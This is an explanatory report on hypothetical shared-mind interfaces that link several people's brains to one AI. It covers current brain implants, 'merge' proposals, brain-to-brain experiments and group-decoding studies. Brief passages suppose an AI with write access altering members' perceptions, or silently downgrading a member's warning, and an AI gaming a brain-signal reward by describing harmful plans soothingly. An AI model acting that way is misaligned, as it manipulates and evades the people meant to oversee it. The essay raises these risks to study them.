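# Shared-mind interfaces: connecting several people directly to one AI system, and whether they would stay in control

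## What a shared-mind interface is, and what exists today

A shared-mind interface gives two or more people direct neural links to the same AI system so that they can act together with it in real time. The links could be brain implants, or sensors and stimulators outside the skull. Nobody has built one. The idea grows out of brain-computer interfaces (BCIs), which record a person's brain activity and turn it into commands or text, and out of a few experiments that passed simple signals from one brain to another. It also draws on an ambition that Elon Musk, Sam Altman and others have voiced for years, that people should join with AI closely enough not to be left behind by it. Advocates call this "the merge".

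Suppose five engineers have to decide the order in which to restore a region's substations after a storm. Each has an implant connected to the same AI, which holds the grid maps, weather data and crew rosters. Nobody talks or types. One engineer, who once worked at a substation by the river, notices it near the top of the draft plan and thinks its basement must be under water.

Electrodes in her cortex record the firing of nearby neurons. A decoder, the model that estimates what a person means, sees or intends from recorded brain activity, turns the recording into something like "not that one, flooded". A combination rule then merges her signal, the other four people's signals and possibly the AI's own judgement into one decision. The rule might count votes, give more weight to people who know the site, or let a single objection block a step. The AI revises the plan, and stimulators in the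 five engineers' heads deliver a pattern that each of them perceives, perhaps as a flicker at one spot on an imagined map. Her next thought starts from that flicker, the electrodes record it, and the loop repeats. The five people together are the linked group, and each is a member.

The decoder in this loop has to infer some of what a person is trying to say. *Superintelligence, Superintimate*, an essay on AI in neural interfaces, describes a speech implant published by Willett and colleagues in 2023. A neural network takes counts of neural spikes from 192 channels in 50-millisecond slices and outputs a probability for each unit of speech sound. A language model then assembles the most likely sentence. Nearly one word in four was wrong, and where the recording was ambiguous, the words came partly from the language model's statistics of English. In *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026), a statement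 about a company discussed later, OpenAI expects AI to interpret a user's intent from limited and noisy signals. So some of what reaches the linked group as a member's contribution would be a model's best guess at it.

That matters because of the alignment problem. An AI is aligned if its goals and behaviour fit the wishes of the people it serves. Developers cannot program this in directly, because they train AI systems on data and examples and can only partly inspect the result. Some advocates of the merge expect neural links to make alignment easier. The links could also make it harder, because an AI with access to a stimulator can alter the people who are supposed to notice its mistakes.

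### The four conditions, and some cases that fail them

In a shared-mind interface, several people each have a direct neural link to the same AI, a connection that bypasses muscles and sense organs. The people and the AI act jointly in real time, so one member's signal can change what the others do while they are still deciding.

The shared AI has to contribute something of its own to the task, such as a plan or an objection, so a program that only averages five people's signals does not count. Being a machine-learning model is not enough, since practically every modern decoder is one.

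A team that types to one chatbot in a shared window meets every condition except the neural links. The team differs from the five engineers in speed, but the more important difference is probably that the chatbot receives only what someone chose to type, and the rest of the team can scroll up and read it.

An implant has already connected one user to a chatbot. In October 2026 Neuralink, Musk's implant company, published the results of a 72-hour hackathon with a participant in its speech trial. According to NTN24's *Neuralink de Elon Musk lanza novedoso chip que permite la comunicación* (2026), one prototype lets the user start an agent running on Grok, the chatbot from Musk's AI company, by thinking of saying "Hey Neuralink" together with a task. This prototype combines a neural link, a capable AI and action in real time, but it has only one user. If two such participants worked on one job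 with the same agent, the system would only just meet the definition of a shared-mind interface.

Some systems join brains without an AI. A brain-to-brain interface connects a BCI on one person to a brain stimulator on another, so that a signal passes between them without speech or movement. *Toward 6G-enabled Brain Computer Interfaces* (Hafi, Brik and colleagues, 2026) dates the first demonstrations to 2013, and a later experiment called BrainNet let three people play a simple game together in this way. Most collaborative BCIs, which pool brain signals from several people to make one decision or control one device, also belong in this category because they have no AI that contributes anything of its own.

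Some group-decision software polls a committee and uses a combination rule to compute a joint ranking. It has no neural links and often no AI. Whoever chooses the rule still has power over the result, just as a chair can steer a meeting by choosing the order of the votes.

Read access is the ability to record a person's brain activity, and write access is the ability to change it by stimulation. The four conditions deliberately don't require write access, so five people whose implants only record, with the AI answering on an ordinary screen, would still be using a shared-mind interface. Their system would be much less risky than the engineers' loop. *Superintelligence, Superintimate* ranks the power to influence behaviour as the gravest long-term risk of two-way links, ahead of the theft of neural data, and a read-only system lacks the most direct means of influencing behaviour.

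### Three ways to wire it

The definition does not specify what path the signals take. Three possible layouts differ in what the AI can read and what it can alter. All three are sketches, and the claims about them below are inferences from how the parts work.

In the simplest layout, the AI is a hub linked to every member, and the members have no links to each other. Only the AI receives all five decoded streams. It applies the combination rule to them and returns a plan. If the implants only record, the AI influences the members through a screen, and they can argue with what they read. But a member who wants to know what the other four think must still trust the AI's summary or ask them aloud. If the implants also stimulate, the AI can change each member's perceptions separately, without the others noticing.

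The AI can also translate between members. Different brains encode the same idea in different patterns of neurons, so one person's brain could not make sense of a raw copy of another's activity. A translator model is a learned model that converts one person's brain activity into stimulation that another person's brain can use. A group of five has twenty one-way channels, since each member sends to four others. Instead of training twenty translators, a designer could convert everyone's activity into a common format and back. This would take ten models, five for each direction, but every exchange would then depend on that one format.

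This layout requires write access. The AI sees all the traffic between members and can alter what each member takes to be a colleague's thought. The engineer's certainty about the flooded basement might reach the other four as mild doubt, and nobody would find out unless she said in words that she was certain.

The most intimate version is the exocortex, a computer system outside the skull that works as an added part of a person's brain. Five people who shared one would have a common memory and perhaps a common source of ideas. If the engineer tried to remember how high the river rose in the last flood, a figure that a colleague once knew would come to her without her sending a query. The exocortex would have to record continuously from much of the brain, and would capture thoughts that a member had not finished or had not decided to share. It could also alter which memories and ideas come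 to mind.

*Why I'm leaving OpenAI to build telepathy* (Bashkansky, 2026) describes a single-user version of this. Bashkansky is a researcher who had just moved to Conduit, a start-up that works on turning thoughts into text. In a scene set in 2035, she wonders about a problem, catches glimpses of websites, gets flashes of intuition and arrives at the answer, and the AI feels like another limb. She presents this as a happy outcome, and it may be one. But the scene includes no message that the user could inspect, and it is hard to see how she would tell her own intuitions from ones the system supplied.

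A real design might well mix the three, with a hub for decisions and an exocortex for memory, say.

### What exists in late 2026

No published system connects several people to a frontier AI (one of the most capable models of its day) through implants. Hafi and colleagues list an "internet of minds" among the future uses of 6G, the next generation of mobile networks. Today's implants are used in individual patients, most of whom are paralysed or cannot speak.

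Barely a hundred people worldwide had received an implanted BCI in clinical trials by October 2026, according to Infobae's *Exingeniero de Neuralink lanzó startup que compite con empresas de chips cerebrales* (2026). The number with Neuralink implants rose from 12 by September 2025 to 21 by January 2026, according to a Reuters report that Human Progress reproduces. Seven of Neuralink's participants are in Britain, according to NIHR UCLH BRC's *Seven patients now participating in Neuralink trial*. The newest count is the company's own "30+", from 25 November 2026. It came with the news that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had allowed Neuralink to begin a pivotal trial, the late-stage kind that can support an application to sell a device (Engadget, *Neuralink receives FDA approval for 'pivotal' brain implant trial in ALS patients*, 2026). The participants will have ALS, a disease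 that destroys the nerve cells controlling voluntary muscles. As Silverman (2026) points out in *Elon Musk's Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain*, permission to run the trial is not approval of the implant, and Neuralink has not said how many people will take part.

The first recipient was Noland Arbaugh, who is paralysed from the neck down. In January 2024, according to Vance's *The Merge*, a surgeon removed a disc of his skull and a robot sewed fine threads carrying electrodes into his motor cortex, the region that controls movement. The implant has 1,024 electrodes. Early versions spread them over 64 threads, while current ones use up to 128 thinner threads, according to Basenor's *Neuralink Shows Trial Participants Driving Wheelchairs With Their Minds* (2026), a vendor's blog post that cites Neuralink's documentation.

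Tesla Mag's *Neuralink* (2026), a dossier that relies entirely on the company's own publications, gives the fullest account of what people do with the device. Participants steer a cursor by trying to move a hand, and after some minutes they stop thinking about the hand. Some have typed up to 40 words a minute by assigning ten letters to ten imagined fingers. One man fed himself with a robotic arm, and a medical student uses his implant for as long as 17 hours a day. Some of Arbaugh's threads pulled back after surgery, and Neuralink then made changes. It reports that the signal improved in 18 of the next 20 participants and that the device has caused no serious adverse events.

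Outsiders have little evidence for checking that last claim. *Clinical safety assessment of implanted brain-computer interfaces* (Tu, 2026) reviews the evidence for implants that penetrate the cortex, lie on its surface or sit in the brain's veins. The groups of patients are small and sometimes overlap between studies, long-term follow-up is incomplete, and Tu declines to call any of the designs generally safe. Tu also treats stimulation as an exposure in addition to the implant itself. Write access would therefore expose a member to some medical risk, even before considering the AI.

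Neuralink's rivals include Synchron, Precision Neuroscience and Paradromics. Paradromics (2026) announced in September that the first participant with its Connexus implant, a Michigan woman with motor neuron disease, had used it to speak in real time. In earlier tasks she had copied sentences that researchers chose, but this time she chose her own words and talked with her grandchildren on a live phone call.

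Arbaugh's implant and the leading speech implants record from brain areas that prepare movement, including the movements of speech, so they pick up attempts to do something. *Superintelligence, Superintimate* compares such a decoder to the repair of a broken wire between intention and action, and argues that it does not reach the patient's private thoughts. That seems broadly right for present devices. An engineer with a current implant therefore could not tell the AI that a basement is flooded just by thinking it. She would have to try to say it, or steer a cursor to the substation and cross it out. Five people with the best implants of 2026 would have something close to a silent group chat with an AI. But the protection of private thoughts comes from where surgeons place the electrodes, and several companies want to record from much more of the brain.

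Some devices also write to the brain, but they are crude and far from able to deliver a colleague's thought. In adaptive deep brain stimulation, a treatment for Parkinson's disease, an implant measures the strength of one brain rhythm and adjusts its current to match, many times a second. It both reads and writes, but within one person and using a small algorithm rather than a frontier AI. *Brain-computer interfaces are here but long road ahead* (Alexander, June 2026) reported on a stroke patient with an implant from the German company CorTec. The device stimulated his cortex to help him recover movement, and he also used it to control a computer. CorTec's chief executive believes that no single implant had done both in one patient before. Neuralink's planned Blindsight device would stimulate the visual cortex to give blind people some sight. According to Tesla North's *From Paralysis to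 Neuroscience* (2026), Musk said in January that the device was ready for human trials once regulators agreed, and that the first images would have low resolution.

### The attempts to do without surgery

Few healthy engineers would have brain surgery to help them plan repairs, so a shared-mind interface for people who aren't patients probably depends on less invasive hardware. Merge Labs is the best-funded attempt to build such hardware. It has raised $252 million in seed money from OpenAI, Bain Capital, the games entrepreneur Gabe Newell and others, according to Core Memory's *OpenAI and Sam Altman Back A Bold New Take*. Its co-founders include Sam Altman, who OpenAI says is involved in a personal capacity, the Caltech researcher Mikhail Shapiro, and the ultrasound specialists Sumner Norman and Tyson Aflalo.

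Merge Labs plans to combine ultrasound with engineered proteins. Ultrasound reaches centimetres into the brain, while the electrodes of current implants reach millimetres. The proteins would attach to neurons and make their activity show up more clearly in the echo. Ultrasound can also modulate brain activity, so it might one day provide write access too. The hope is to do this without surgery, but Core Memory reports that an early device might sit beneath the skull, on the dura, the membrane around the brain. The proteins would presumably need a gene therapy, and none exists that could spread widely enough through an adult brain. One of the founders expects many years of work, and a report in *Nature*, cited in Il Sole 24 Ore's *OpenAI sets out to compete with Neuralink's 'brain chips'*, gives a timescale of decades.

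Other groups use ultrasound without the proteins, by tracking blood flow, which rises where neurons are active. Bridge Neurotech, which like Merge Labs grew out of a non-profit called Forest Neurotech, emerged in October 2026 with $13.5 million for a wearable device. It will license its ultrasound chips from the manufacturer Butterfly Network, according to Constantin's *'The pieces are finally in place'* (2026). A third company, Aleph, published a detailed picture of the blood vessels in a living human brain, taken through the intact skull. Aleph's *Ultrasound imaging of the brain* (2026) also argues against electrodes, because a thousand of them capture at most 0.001% of the brain, enough to steer a cursor, while thoughts spread over the whole brain. Aleph has a product to promote, but its point about coverage is fair. However, its picture shows only blood vessels, not thoughts, and blood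 flow takes a second or more to respond to neurons, which is a drawback for a system that has to work in real time.

Conduit, Bashkansky's company, records brain activity from outside the head and relies on large amounts of data. It pairs the recordings with the text that people were writing at the time, and trains a model to predict text with the same meaning. By her account, each tenfold increase in the hours recorded improves the match by the same amount. She compares the current stage to GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, which wrote fluent paragraphs but had trouble staying coherent. For now, Conduit only reads brain activity. In her essay, she predicts that AI models will take in encoded thoughts directly, without text in between, in 2030, and that Conduit will only be starting on general write access to the brain by then.

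Subsense, a start-up in Palo Alto, proposes to read and stimulate the brain with magnetic nanoparticles that the user would sniff and a headset would control. The headset on display at its September 2026 event was a non-working mock-up, according to International Business Times' *AI Pioneer Ray Kurzweil Joins Startup Building Brain Interface*.

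## The proposals, and why their authors think they would be safe

Neuralink's trials are for people who are paralysed or cannot speak, but Musk founded the company because of AI. *Neuralink and the Brain's Magical Future*, which Tim Urban wrote for his blog Wait But Why in 2017 after interviewing Musk, gives the fullest account of his reasoning. Musk expected AI to far surpass human abilities, and he feared that a small group could monopolise it or that it could go rogue. He had a remedy for each, and the one for monopoly is easier to defend.

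### The merge

Musk divides the brain into two layers. The limbic system produces drives and emotions such as hunger and fear, while the cortex reasons and plans. An interface that reached the whole brain would add a "digital tertiary layer", a link to an AI in the cloud that is customised for that user. People say "I'm hungry", not "my limbic system is hungry", and Musk thinks a user whose AI finds an answer would likewise say "I got it". Futurism's *Here’s Everything You Need to Know about Elon Musk’s Human/AI Brain Merge* quotes him saying that in a sense the layer already exists, because people have phones and computers. He thinks the problem is the slow connection, especially for output, since people type on a phone with only two thumbs.

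His remedy for a rogue AI is to widen that connection. He argues that the AI will carry on without people if they are too slow to talk to, and that the more separate it is from them, the more likely it is to turn on them. In his view, a fast enough link would make the AI relate to the user's cortex as the cortex relates to the limbic system, so it would no longer be a separate party that could turn on the user.

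Musk draws a conclusion about goals from a premise about speed without explaining how one follows from the other. A fast link could carry an AI's bad goals into the partnership as easily as the user's good ones. Urban was sympathetic, but he wrote that he understood the idea of being the AI one night and lost it the next day, when he tried to explain it to a friend. He also asked Musk whether a computer would still think far too fast for a brain to keep up. Musk answered that more bandwidth would not solve every problem but was "directionally correct". In an early summary of the plan, *Elon Musk wants to enhance us as superhuman cyborgs* (2017), The Kurzweil Library asked how an inferior intelligence would know that it had achieved full symbiosis with a superior one. A user's feeling of oneness with the AI could not prove that they had. Urban's list of dangers includes a hacker using the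 implant to change someone's vote without their knowledge.

The proposed remedy for monopoly is wide access. Musk argues by analogy that a world where everyone comes from Krypton is fine, but a single Superman with Hitler's personality is a problem. Anyone who wanted an AI extension could have one, and "billions of individual human-AI symbiotes" would decide the future together. Urban adds that AI spread so widely would have varied goals, so people would be less likely to lose control of all of it at once. This argument would apply about as well to billions of people with good chatbots, because it doesn't depend on the AI feeling like part of its user. But it only works if the extensions are independent of each other. If most of them ran on models from the same few companies, one company's update could change a large share of them overnight.

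Both remedies give each user a private AI and leave users as separate from each other as they are now. Musk comes closest to a joint system when he says that an AI linked to the "sum" of many people's wills would produce outcomes that many people want, but he doesn't offer the rule needed to combine those wills. In 2017 he guessed that people without disabilities could use such a device in eight to ten years, or between 2025 and 2027.

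Altman uses the word more loosely in his essay *The Merge* (2017). He writes that people could plug electrodes into their brains or "all just become really close friends with a chatbot". His safety argument is that two species will fight if both want to be dominant and only one can be, so it would be better to have one team whose members all care about each other's well-being. He calls this "probably our best-case scenario". In the bad case he describes, humanity serves as a starter program for digital intelligence and then fades away.

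The caring would make such a team safe, but Altman gives no mechanism for producing it. He also believes that the merge has already begun, and his evidence is that people take instructions from their phones, social media feeds determine how people feel, and he himself finds the algorithms very hard to resist. These are odd examples in favour of merging, because in each of them the human side is losing control. He returned to the idea in 2025, writing that "the merge happens slowly", according to TechRadar's *We are past the event horizon*. His team consists of two whole species, and he doesn't discuss a small group that shares one AI. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Merge We're Not Ready For* (2026), a commentary on the essay, picks out this "assumption of scale" as a curious feature of such writing.

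### Enhancement, merge and alignment aid

The philosopher Robert Long, as cited in niplav's *Brain-Computer Interfaces and AI Alignment*, distinguishes three ways neural links might help with AI safety. Enhancement would make people more capable, so that they could keep up with AI or solve the alignment problem themselves. A merge would join people and AI into one system. Alignment aid would use brain recordings to give an AI more information about what people value.

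These need different hardware. Alignment aid needs only read access, while a merge in Musk's sense needs write access too. Enhancement can be designed with or without write access, and some versions leave powerful AI out of the link. Most of the proposals that connect people to each other are forms of enhancement, and their authors are relying on the good sense of the people being connected.

In January 2023, 16 researchers and specialists spent two hours at a Foresight workshop listing ways that neurotechnology might help with alignment. *Distillation of Neurotech and Alignment Workshop January 2023* sorts their ideas into six clusters. BCIs could extract human knowledge that people never write down. Neurotechnology could enhance people in general, or show how people come to have values, so that developers could train AI in a similar way. People could interleave their thinking with an AI's,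 which the participants called cyborgism. Computers could emulate whole brains. BCIs could also supply a reward signal. One of the two contacts for the write-up is someone named Sumner at Convergent Research, presumably Sumner Norman, who later co-founded Merge Labs.

Two of these clusters include ideas for groups of living people, and the cluster on whole brains includes a team of emulated people who would work on alignment together. In the enhancement cluster, participants suggested brain-to-brain links that would help AI researchers cooperate by letting them send each other a concept together with its meaning and context. The safety claim is that this would speed up alignment work. But niplav points out that people working to make AI more powerful could use the same devices, which might cancel out the gain.

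Using people's brain responses as a reward signal comes closer to a shared-mind interface. In reinforcement learning, developers train an AI by giving it a numerical reward, and the AI learns to act in ways that earn more. In the live version of the proposal, the AI would present hypothetical actions to large numbers of people, read their reactions from their brains and treat those reactions as its reward. Many people would then have neural links to one AI at the same time, though they would mainly judge its actions rather than work with it. A commenter under the write-up thought that a crude signal of disgust or fear might be more trustworthy than feedback from another AI, particularly if it came from several people. The commenter also thought a smartwatch that measures sweating might be enough to detect it. The weakness is that an AI trained this way learns to produce whatever reactions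 earn it reward. If people feel disgust only at what they understand, an AI could earn a good score by describing a harmful plan in a soothing way.

The participants also ranked the clusters by impact on alignment, feasibility, development time and cost. The approaches they thought would help alignment most were also the ones they thought least feasible and slowest to develop. This is a problem for the whole field if powerful AI arrives first, which the participants saw as a major risk. They expected cyborgism, the cluster nearest to a merge, to be slow and hard to achieve, and not to help alignment much even if it succeeded.

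I would not put much weight on the exact order, and neither would the organisers.

The rankings are the quick impressions of a few informed people. Participants chose which group to join, and each group ranked a single variable. Nobody joined the cost group, so the organisers supplied those rankings themselves. The people ranking feasibility had to assume that good enough neurotechnology already existed.

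### Joining people to each other

Several writers have proposed wiring human brains together. *Coalescing Minds* (Sotala and Valpola, 2012) is the oldest detailed version. A commenter under niplav's post, who asked why nobody had suggested the idea, argued that people could become superintelligent as a group, with narrow AI used only to translate between brains. The commenter thought this could hardly be dangerous because humans already have human values on average.

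Sotala and Valpola's paper considers three ways to merge minds. The first is to connect two brains directly, imitating the 200 to 250 million nerve fibres that join the two halves of one brain. When surgeons cut those fibres, each half seems to have its own knowledge and attention. Sotala and Valpola reason that joining two brains would do the reverse and leave one mind with one focus of attention, which would waste much of the benefit. The second is to upload both people to a computer and link them in software, but they expect that technology to come later.

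They prefer an exocortex. Each person would first grow together with a device of their own, over months or perhaps years, and the devices would then connect to each other. This depends on three assumptions:

- Most of the cortex runs variations of one general algorithm, so engineers would not have to copy hundreds of different ones. As evidence, the paper cites young animals whose auditory cortex developed visual representations after surgeons rerouted signals from the eyes to it.
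- Attention works by competition. Each area of the cortex holds rival interpretations of its input, and the one with most support from other areas wins. An exocortex with enough connections could tip that balance and be tipped in turn, and so become part of the same mind.
- The cortex already moves information between its areas, as when long-term memories settle there after forming elsewhere, so knowledge could move into the exocortex too.

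If exocortices had a standard interface, two strangers could link up as easily as two people who speak the same language.

The main benefit would be finding connections that neither person knows to look for. An economist linked to a physicist could notice that a problem in one field resembles a problem in the other, without first guessing which parts of physics to ask about. The closest the proposals come to a safety claim is an argument about trust. Members of an ordinary group are tempted to let others do the work, and allies can betray each other. People who merged their minds could verify each other's commitment, and a full merger would leave no separate parties who could break the agreement.

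That protects the members from each other. It has little to do with AI, because the exocortex extends a person and has no aims of its own. Sotala and Valpola also warn that two minds could be mistaken in thinking they want the same things, that the merger could create preferences neither of them had, and that an enemy could build a flawed mind to sabotage the group. They leave open whether merged minds could separate again without serious damage, and whether knowledge can pass between minds without values coming along. The second question would become pressing if somebody replaced the neutral exocortex with a frontier AI, which has its own tendencies from training.

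In *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods*, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen proposes connecting people's brains to each other and leaving the AI out. He argues that people alive today aren't capable enough to work out how to build advanced AI that leads to a good future, so the world needs far more capable people. He doubts that connecting a brain to a computer would help much with the necessary philosophical work, because programmers don't know how to write code that transforms neural signals in a way a mind would find useful. Neurons already organise themselves usefully when connected to other neurons. His design would put many thousands of electrodes into several areas of two people's brains, read signals from each and write them into the other.

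The two people would communicate faster than in speech, spend less effort finding words, and perhaps gain access to each other's thoughts before those became explicit. Benson-Tilsen estimates that connecting them might take around a hundredth of the connections needed to improve links within a single brain. He thinks methods that start from a normal human brain are less likely to distort human values than emulating a brain from scratch.

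He isn't very confident in the idea, though. He doubts that two linked people would be much better at philosophy, notes that today's electrodes kill more neurons than they record, and worries that electrodes wouldn't carry the two-way signalling that real synapses may need for learning. He prefers engineering the genes of future children. The argument against computers also has a gap, because nobody has to write the useful transformation by hand if a model can learn it from data, as decoders already do. But while a model can be trained to predict someone's next sentence, it is much less clear what data would teach it to improve their philosophy.

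### Telepathy in stages

*Telepathy Is (Algorithmically) Easy*, a mid-2026 post on the forum LessWrong, proposes to train the connection itself. Its author calls thought-sharing the easiest way to amplify intelligence once suitable hardware exists, and hopes to learn most of modern algebraic topology from a mathematician in a week instead of a year. The author gives the basic plan about a 55% chance of working, and attributes most of the remaining 45% to the possibility that the early training doesn't scale up.

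The training begins with one person wearing a virtual-reality headset and a suit that produces sensations of touch. Thousands of decoders, with much higher resolution than today's, cover the surface of the brain. Since the computer has data on what the person is seeing and feeling, a model can learn which brain activity goes with which stimulus, and how to produce that activity by stimulating the brain.

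Next, the model learns to predict what the person will write or say a few seconds later. The text comes from Wikipedia, and the delay grows from one second to ten or more. This stage would probably take a few months. The author expects that if the plan fails, it will fail at this stage. Another concern is that if the person is reading from prepared text, the model might learn to detect words the person has already seen, which is easier than detecting a thought as it forms.

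Then a shared translator model connects two people. Each has learned to trigger a transmission deliberately, and a separate decoder checks for the intention to send. At first the messages are very imprecise, and the signal stays weak to limit strange effects. The two people talk constantly while they send. In the author's example, one of them transmits the structure of paraxanthine, a chemical relative of caffeine, and the other takes it for caffeine. They correct the mistake by talking, and both they and the translator improve. The author expects them to communicate faster than speech allows after about four months, and later to make most of their corrections without speaking.

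The author expects that in the most extreme tenth of cases, the pair would be better described as one entity after about a year. The author also expects gains to grow almost linearly as more people join, with some members acting as routers. If scientists learned more about how the brain learns or stores memories, the translator could adapt to its users and spare them much of the practice.

Each member would control both sending and receiving. The author suggests that working memory may resemble FM radio, so members could tune in to each other's channels. Training would also penalise the translator for passing on raw sensations and movement signals, because those cause the worst feelings of losing control. This addresses only the control a member can feel, since a member who decides to receive a message still can't check whether the translator has rendered it faithfully.

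The author considers psychosis the main risk, along with dissociation as people's sense of identity breaks down. The author is about 75% confident that the precautions would prevent immediate hallucinations and psychosis and, if they did, gives an 80% chance of also avoiding a slower, learned form. Together, these estimates imply a 60% chance of avoiding both forms and a 40% chance that at least one occurs.

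The post gives an implanted group of ten a 30% chance of managing a "pivotal act" if somebody solved the hardware problems. AI safety writers use this term for a single decisive action that averts a catastrophe, such as preventing anyone from building an unaligned superintelligence. The 30% looks high beside the author's other numbers. If the 55% chance that telepathy works doesn't already allow for psychosis, and the two risks are independent, the chance of a working and sane group is only about 33%. Nearly every such group would then have to succeed. The figures are guesses, and the author may not have meant them to be combined like this, but the training plan doesn't explain why ten people who communicate very well would be so likely to manage a pivotal act.

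It is also doubtful whether outsiders should want the ten people to stay in control. The safety argument assumes that the ten have ordinary human values and will keep them, but niplav warns that a small group with greatly increased intelligence could become drunk with power.

Commenters also challenged the author on the narrower question of whether anyone can decode speech before it happens. The author had cited a study with 45% accuracy for upcoming speech and 68% for speech in the moment. A commenter replied that the 68% came from a test in which the decoder only had to pick which of ten short phrases the person had been told to say, which is much easier than decoding any new sentence. The author conceded having misread the study, which had used two decoders. One matched speech sounds to the nearest of 50 words, and the other chose among about ten phrases. It is not entirely clear from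 the exchange which decoder produced which figure.

The author then used a different study, in which 256 electrodes gave about 76% accuracy with a vocabulary of 125,000 words, to estimate 60 to 75% accuracy for upcoming speech with the same vocabulary, and over 95% with a hundred times the resolution. The 60 to 75% estimate is optimistic even on the author's own numbers. If prediction kept the same share of accuracy as in the first study (45/68), it would be about 50% accurate. The tests also differed in what the decoder had to do, so there isn't much reason to trust that ratio either. The commenter's main objection still holds that a plan that needs this step to work shouldn't be called the pessimistic case.

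The post covers one of four approaches its author has considered, and ends by discussing the hardware, which the whole argument assumes. The translator carries messages between people and contributes no plans or objections of its own, so the post doesn't describe a shared-mind interface as such.

### What nobody has written down

niplav went looking in 2021 for an explanation of how merging with AI would make AI go well, and couldn't find one. Urban's article was the most thorough case available, and niplav found it unclear whether it described thoughts passing between people and AI or simply better human thinking. It seemed worrying that "a complete company has been built on a vision" with no clear path to success.

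niplav tried to fill the gap by working out what "merge" could mean. An AI could show a person possible outcomes and pursue the ones that the person's brain rated highest. A person could follow the AI's reasoning as it happened and object to suspicious steps. People could take over the parts of an AI most likely to go wrong, such as long-term planning, and leave the short-term work to the machine. Or a person could simply override the AI's choices. niplav concluded that most of these amount to faster interaction with a computer, and a reader added a remark by the researcher Carl Shulman that the plan seems to require an aligned AI to link with in the first place. Even so, collecting the arguments made niplav somewhat more favourable to BCI research than before.

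The later proposals answer parts of the complaint. The Foresight participants named several ways in which brain signals could shape an AI's behaviour, but gave each only a few lines. The telepathy post is much more specific about how people would learn to use a link, including the months of practice involved, but it does not involve a powerful AI. In its statement on Merge Labs, OpenAI says AI would interpret a user's intent, which explains how the interface might work but not why the AI behind it would be safe.

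So the complaint still seems to apply to a shared-mind interface. Anyone answering it would have to explain what happens when the AI and the members disagree. For example, how would the five engineers find out that the AI had discounted the warning about the flooded basement, and what could they then do about it?

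## Turning several people's brain signals into one decision

The combination rule determines whether the warning about the flooded basement changes the plan. Researchers have tested such rules on people, monkeys and rats. The tasks were simple and nearly always had a right answer, so researchers can check whether linked people did better than they would have by voting or talking.

### Three people and a falling block

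In *BrainNet* (Jiang, Stocco and colleagues, 2018), one person combined the signals from two other people's brains. The study tested five groups of three people, who sat in separate rooms and played a game like Tetris. A block fell towards a line with gaps, and one player, the Receiver, decided whether to rotate the block so that it fit. The Receiver could see the block but not the line. The other two, the Senders, could see both, but could only tell the Receiver "rotate" or "don't rotate".

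A Sender looked at a light flashing 17 times a second to send "rotate", or one flashing 15 times a second to send "don't rotate". Each light produces a matching rhythm in the visual part of the brain, which electroencephalography (EEG) can detect through electrodes on the scalp. A magnetic coil at the back of the Receiver's head then gave one pulse for each Sender, eight seconds apart. A strong pulse made the Receiver see a flash, which meant "rotate", and a weak pulse produced no flash. The Receiver also answered by looking at flashing lights. The Senders could then see what the Receiver had done and send a correction before the block landed.

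The groups got 81% of the blocks right, or 13 out of 16, where guessing would give 50%. The researchers sabotaged one Sender in each group by having software send the wrong message in 10 of the 16 trials. The Receivers gradually learned to follow the other Sender. They could do this because the screen showed whose message each pulse carried, and because everyone saw after each trial whether the block had fitted. In much real work, people take longer to find out who was right, and sometimes they never do.

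No group in the study voted or talked instead. Talking would have made the apparatus unnecessary, because a Sender could have said "rotate" aloud. If the reliable Sender was always right, an equal vote between the two Senders, with a coin toss when they disagreed, would have been right in roughly 11 trials out of 16. The Receivers therefore probably did better than an equal vote would have, but worse than the reliable Senders did by themselves.

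### Rats and monkeys

Miguel Nicolelis's laboratory at Duke University published two experiments on the same day in 2015 with groups of linked animals, which it called Brainets.

Pais-Vieira, Chiuffa and colleagues (2015), in *Building an organic computing device with multiple interconnected brains*, used rats with implants that could both record from and stimulate the part of the cortex that handles touch. In the main test, four rats received one of two patterns of electrical pulses at the same moment, and a computer tried to identify the pattern from the activity of their neurons. It was right 74% of the time with four rats and 61% with one. The computer gave more weight to the neurons that distinguished the patterns best. Four independent classifiers that were each right 61% of the time would reach only about 67% by simple majority, so the weighting probably recovered information that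 a majority vote would have lost. But the rats weren't cooperating in the ordinary sense, since they all received the same stimulus and the computer combined their signals.

Other tests did send signals from rat to rat. A message that went from one rat to a second, then a third, then back to the first, survived all four steps 35% of the time. A single rat managed four steps in a row 16% of the time, and chance was about 6%. In the best-known test, the "weather forecast", three rats were correct 41% of the time, compared with 17% without stimulation. The rats received rising or falling temperature and air pressure as pulses, but the computer applied the rule that connects those changes to rain, so the test mainly measured whether signals got through intact rather than the rats' ability to forecast.

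The monkeys' task required more coordination. In *Computing Arm Movements with a Monkey Brainet*, Ramakrishnan, Ifft and colleagues (2015) had two or three monkeys move one virtual arm together, using implants that only recorded brain activity. The monkeys sat in separate rooms, connected only by the arm on the screen. A decoder estimated where each monkey wanted the arm to go, and the computer averaged the estimates. In the three-monkey version, each monkey saw two of the three dimensions and had half the control over each. Over 11 sessions, the share of successful trials rose from 20% to 78%. If one monkey stopped trying, the other two could still reach the target, but they had to produce larger movements. The improvement is relative to the monkeys' own early sessions, and the study could not compare the shared interface with coordinating by talking.

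Two further findings from the monkeys are relevant to linked groups of people. First, the monkeys' brain activity became more alike with training and was more alike on successful trials than on failed ones. Second, when each of two monkeys controlled only one direction of movement, its signals for the other direction faded. At first, those unused signals would have reached the target in 26% of trials, but three weeks later in only 12%.

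### Pooling what people saw

For most collaborative BCIs, researchers record each person separately and combine the recordings later, without connecting the people at all. *Neurotechnologies for Human Cognitive Augmentation* (Cinel, Valeriani and Poli, 2019) describes three ways to do this. A designer can average the raw signals into a kind of group EEG, feed features of everyone's signals into one decoder, or give each person a decoder and combine the decoders' outputs by voting, which often works best.

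Wang and Jung (2011), in *A Collaborative Brain-Computer Interface for Improving Human Performance*, recorded EEG from 20 people who were about to reach left or right, and used a program to predict the direction. It was right 66% of the time with one person's signals, 80% with five people's and 95% with all twenty. If independent voters were each right 66% of the time, a majority vote would be right 78% of the time with five voters and 93% with twenty, so adding people helped about as much as theory predicts. The participants had followed the same sequence of cues on different days, so there was little reason to expect their errors to coincide. The pooled prediction came a fraction of a second before a hand would have moved, but it could hardly have been more accurate than asking the participants, because an arrow had just shown them which way to reach.

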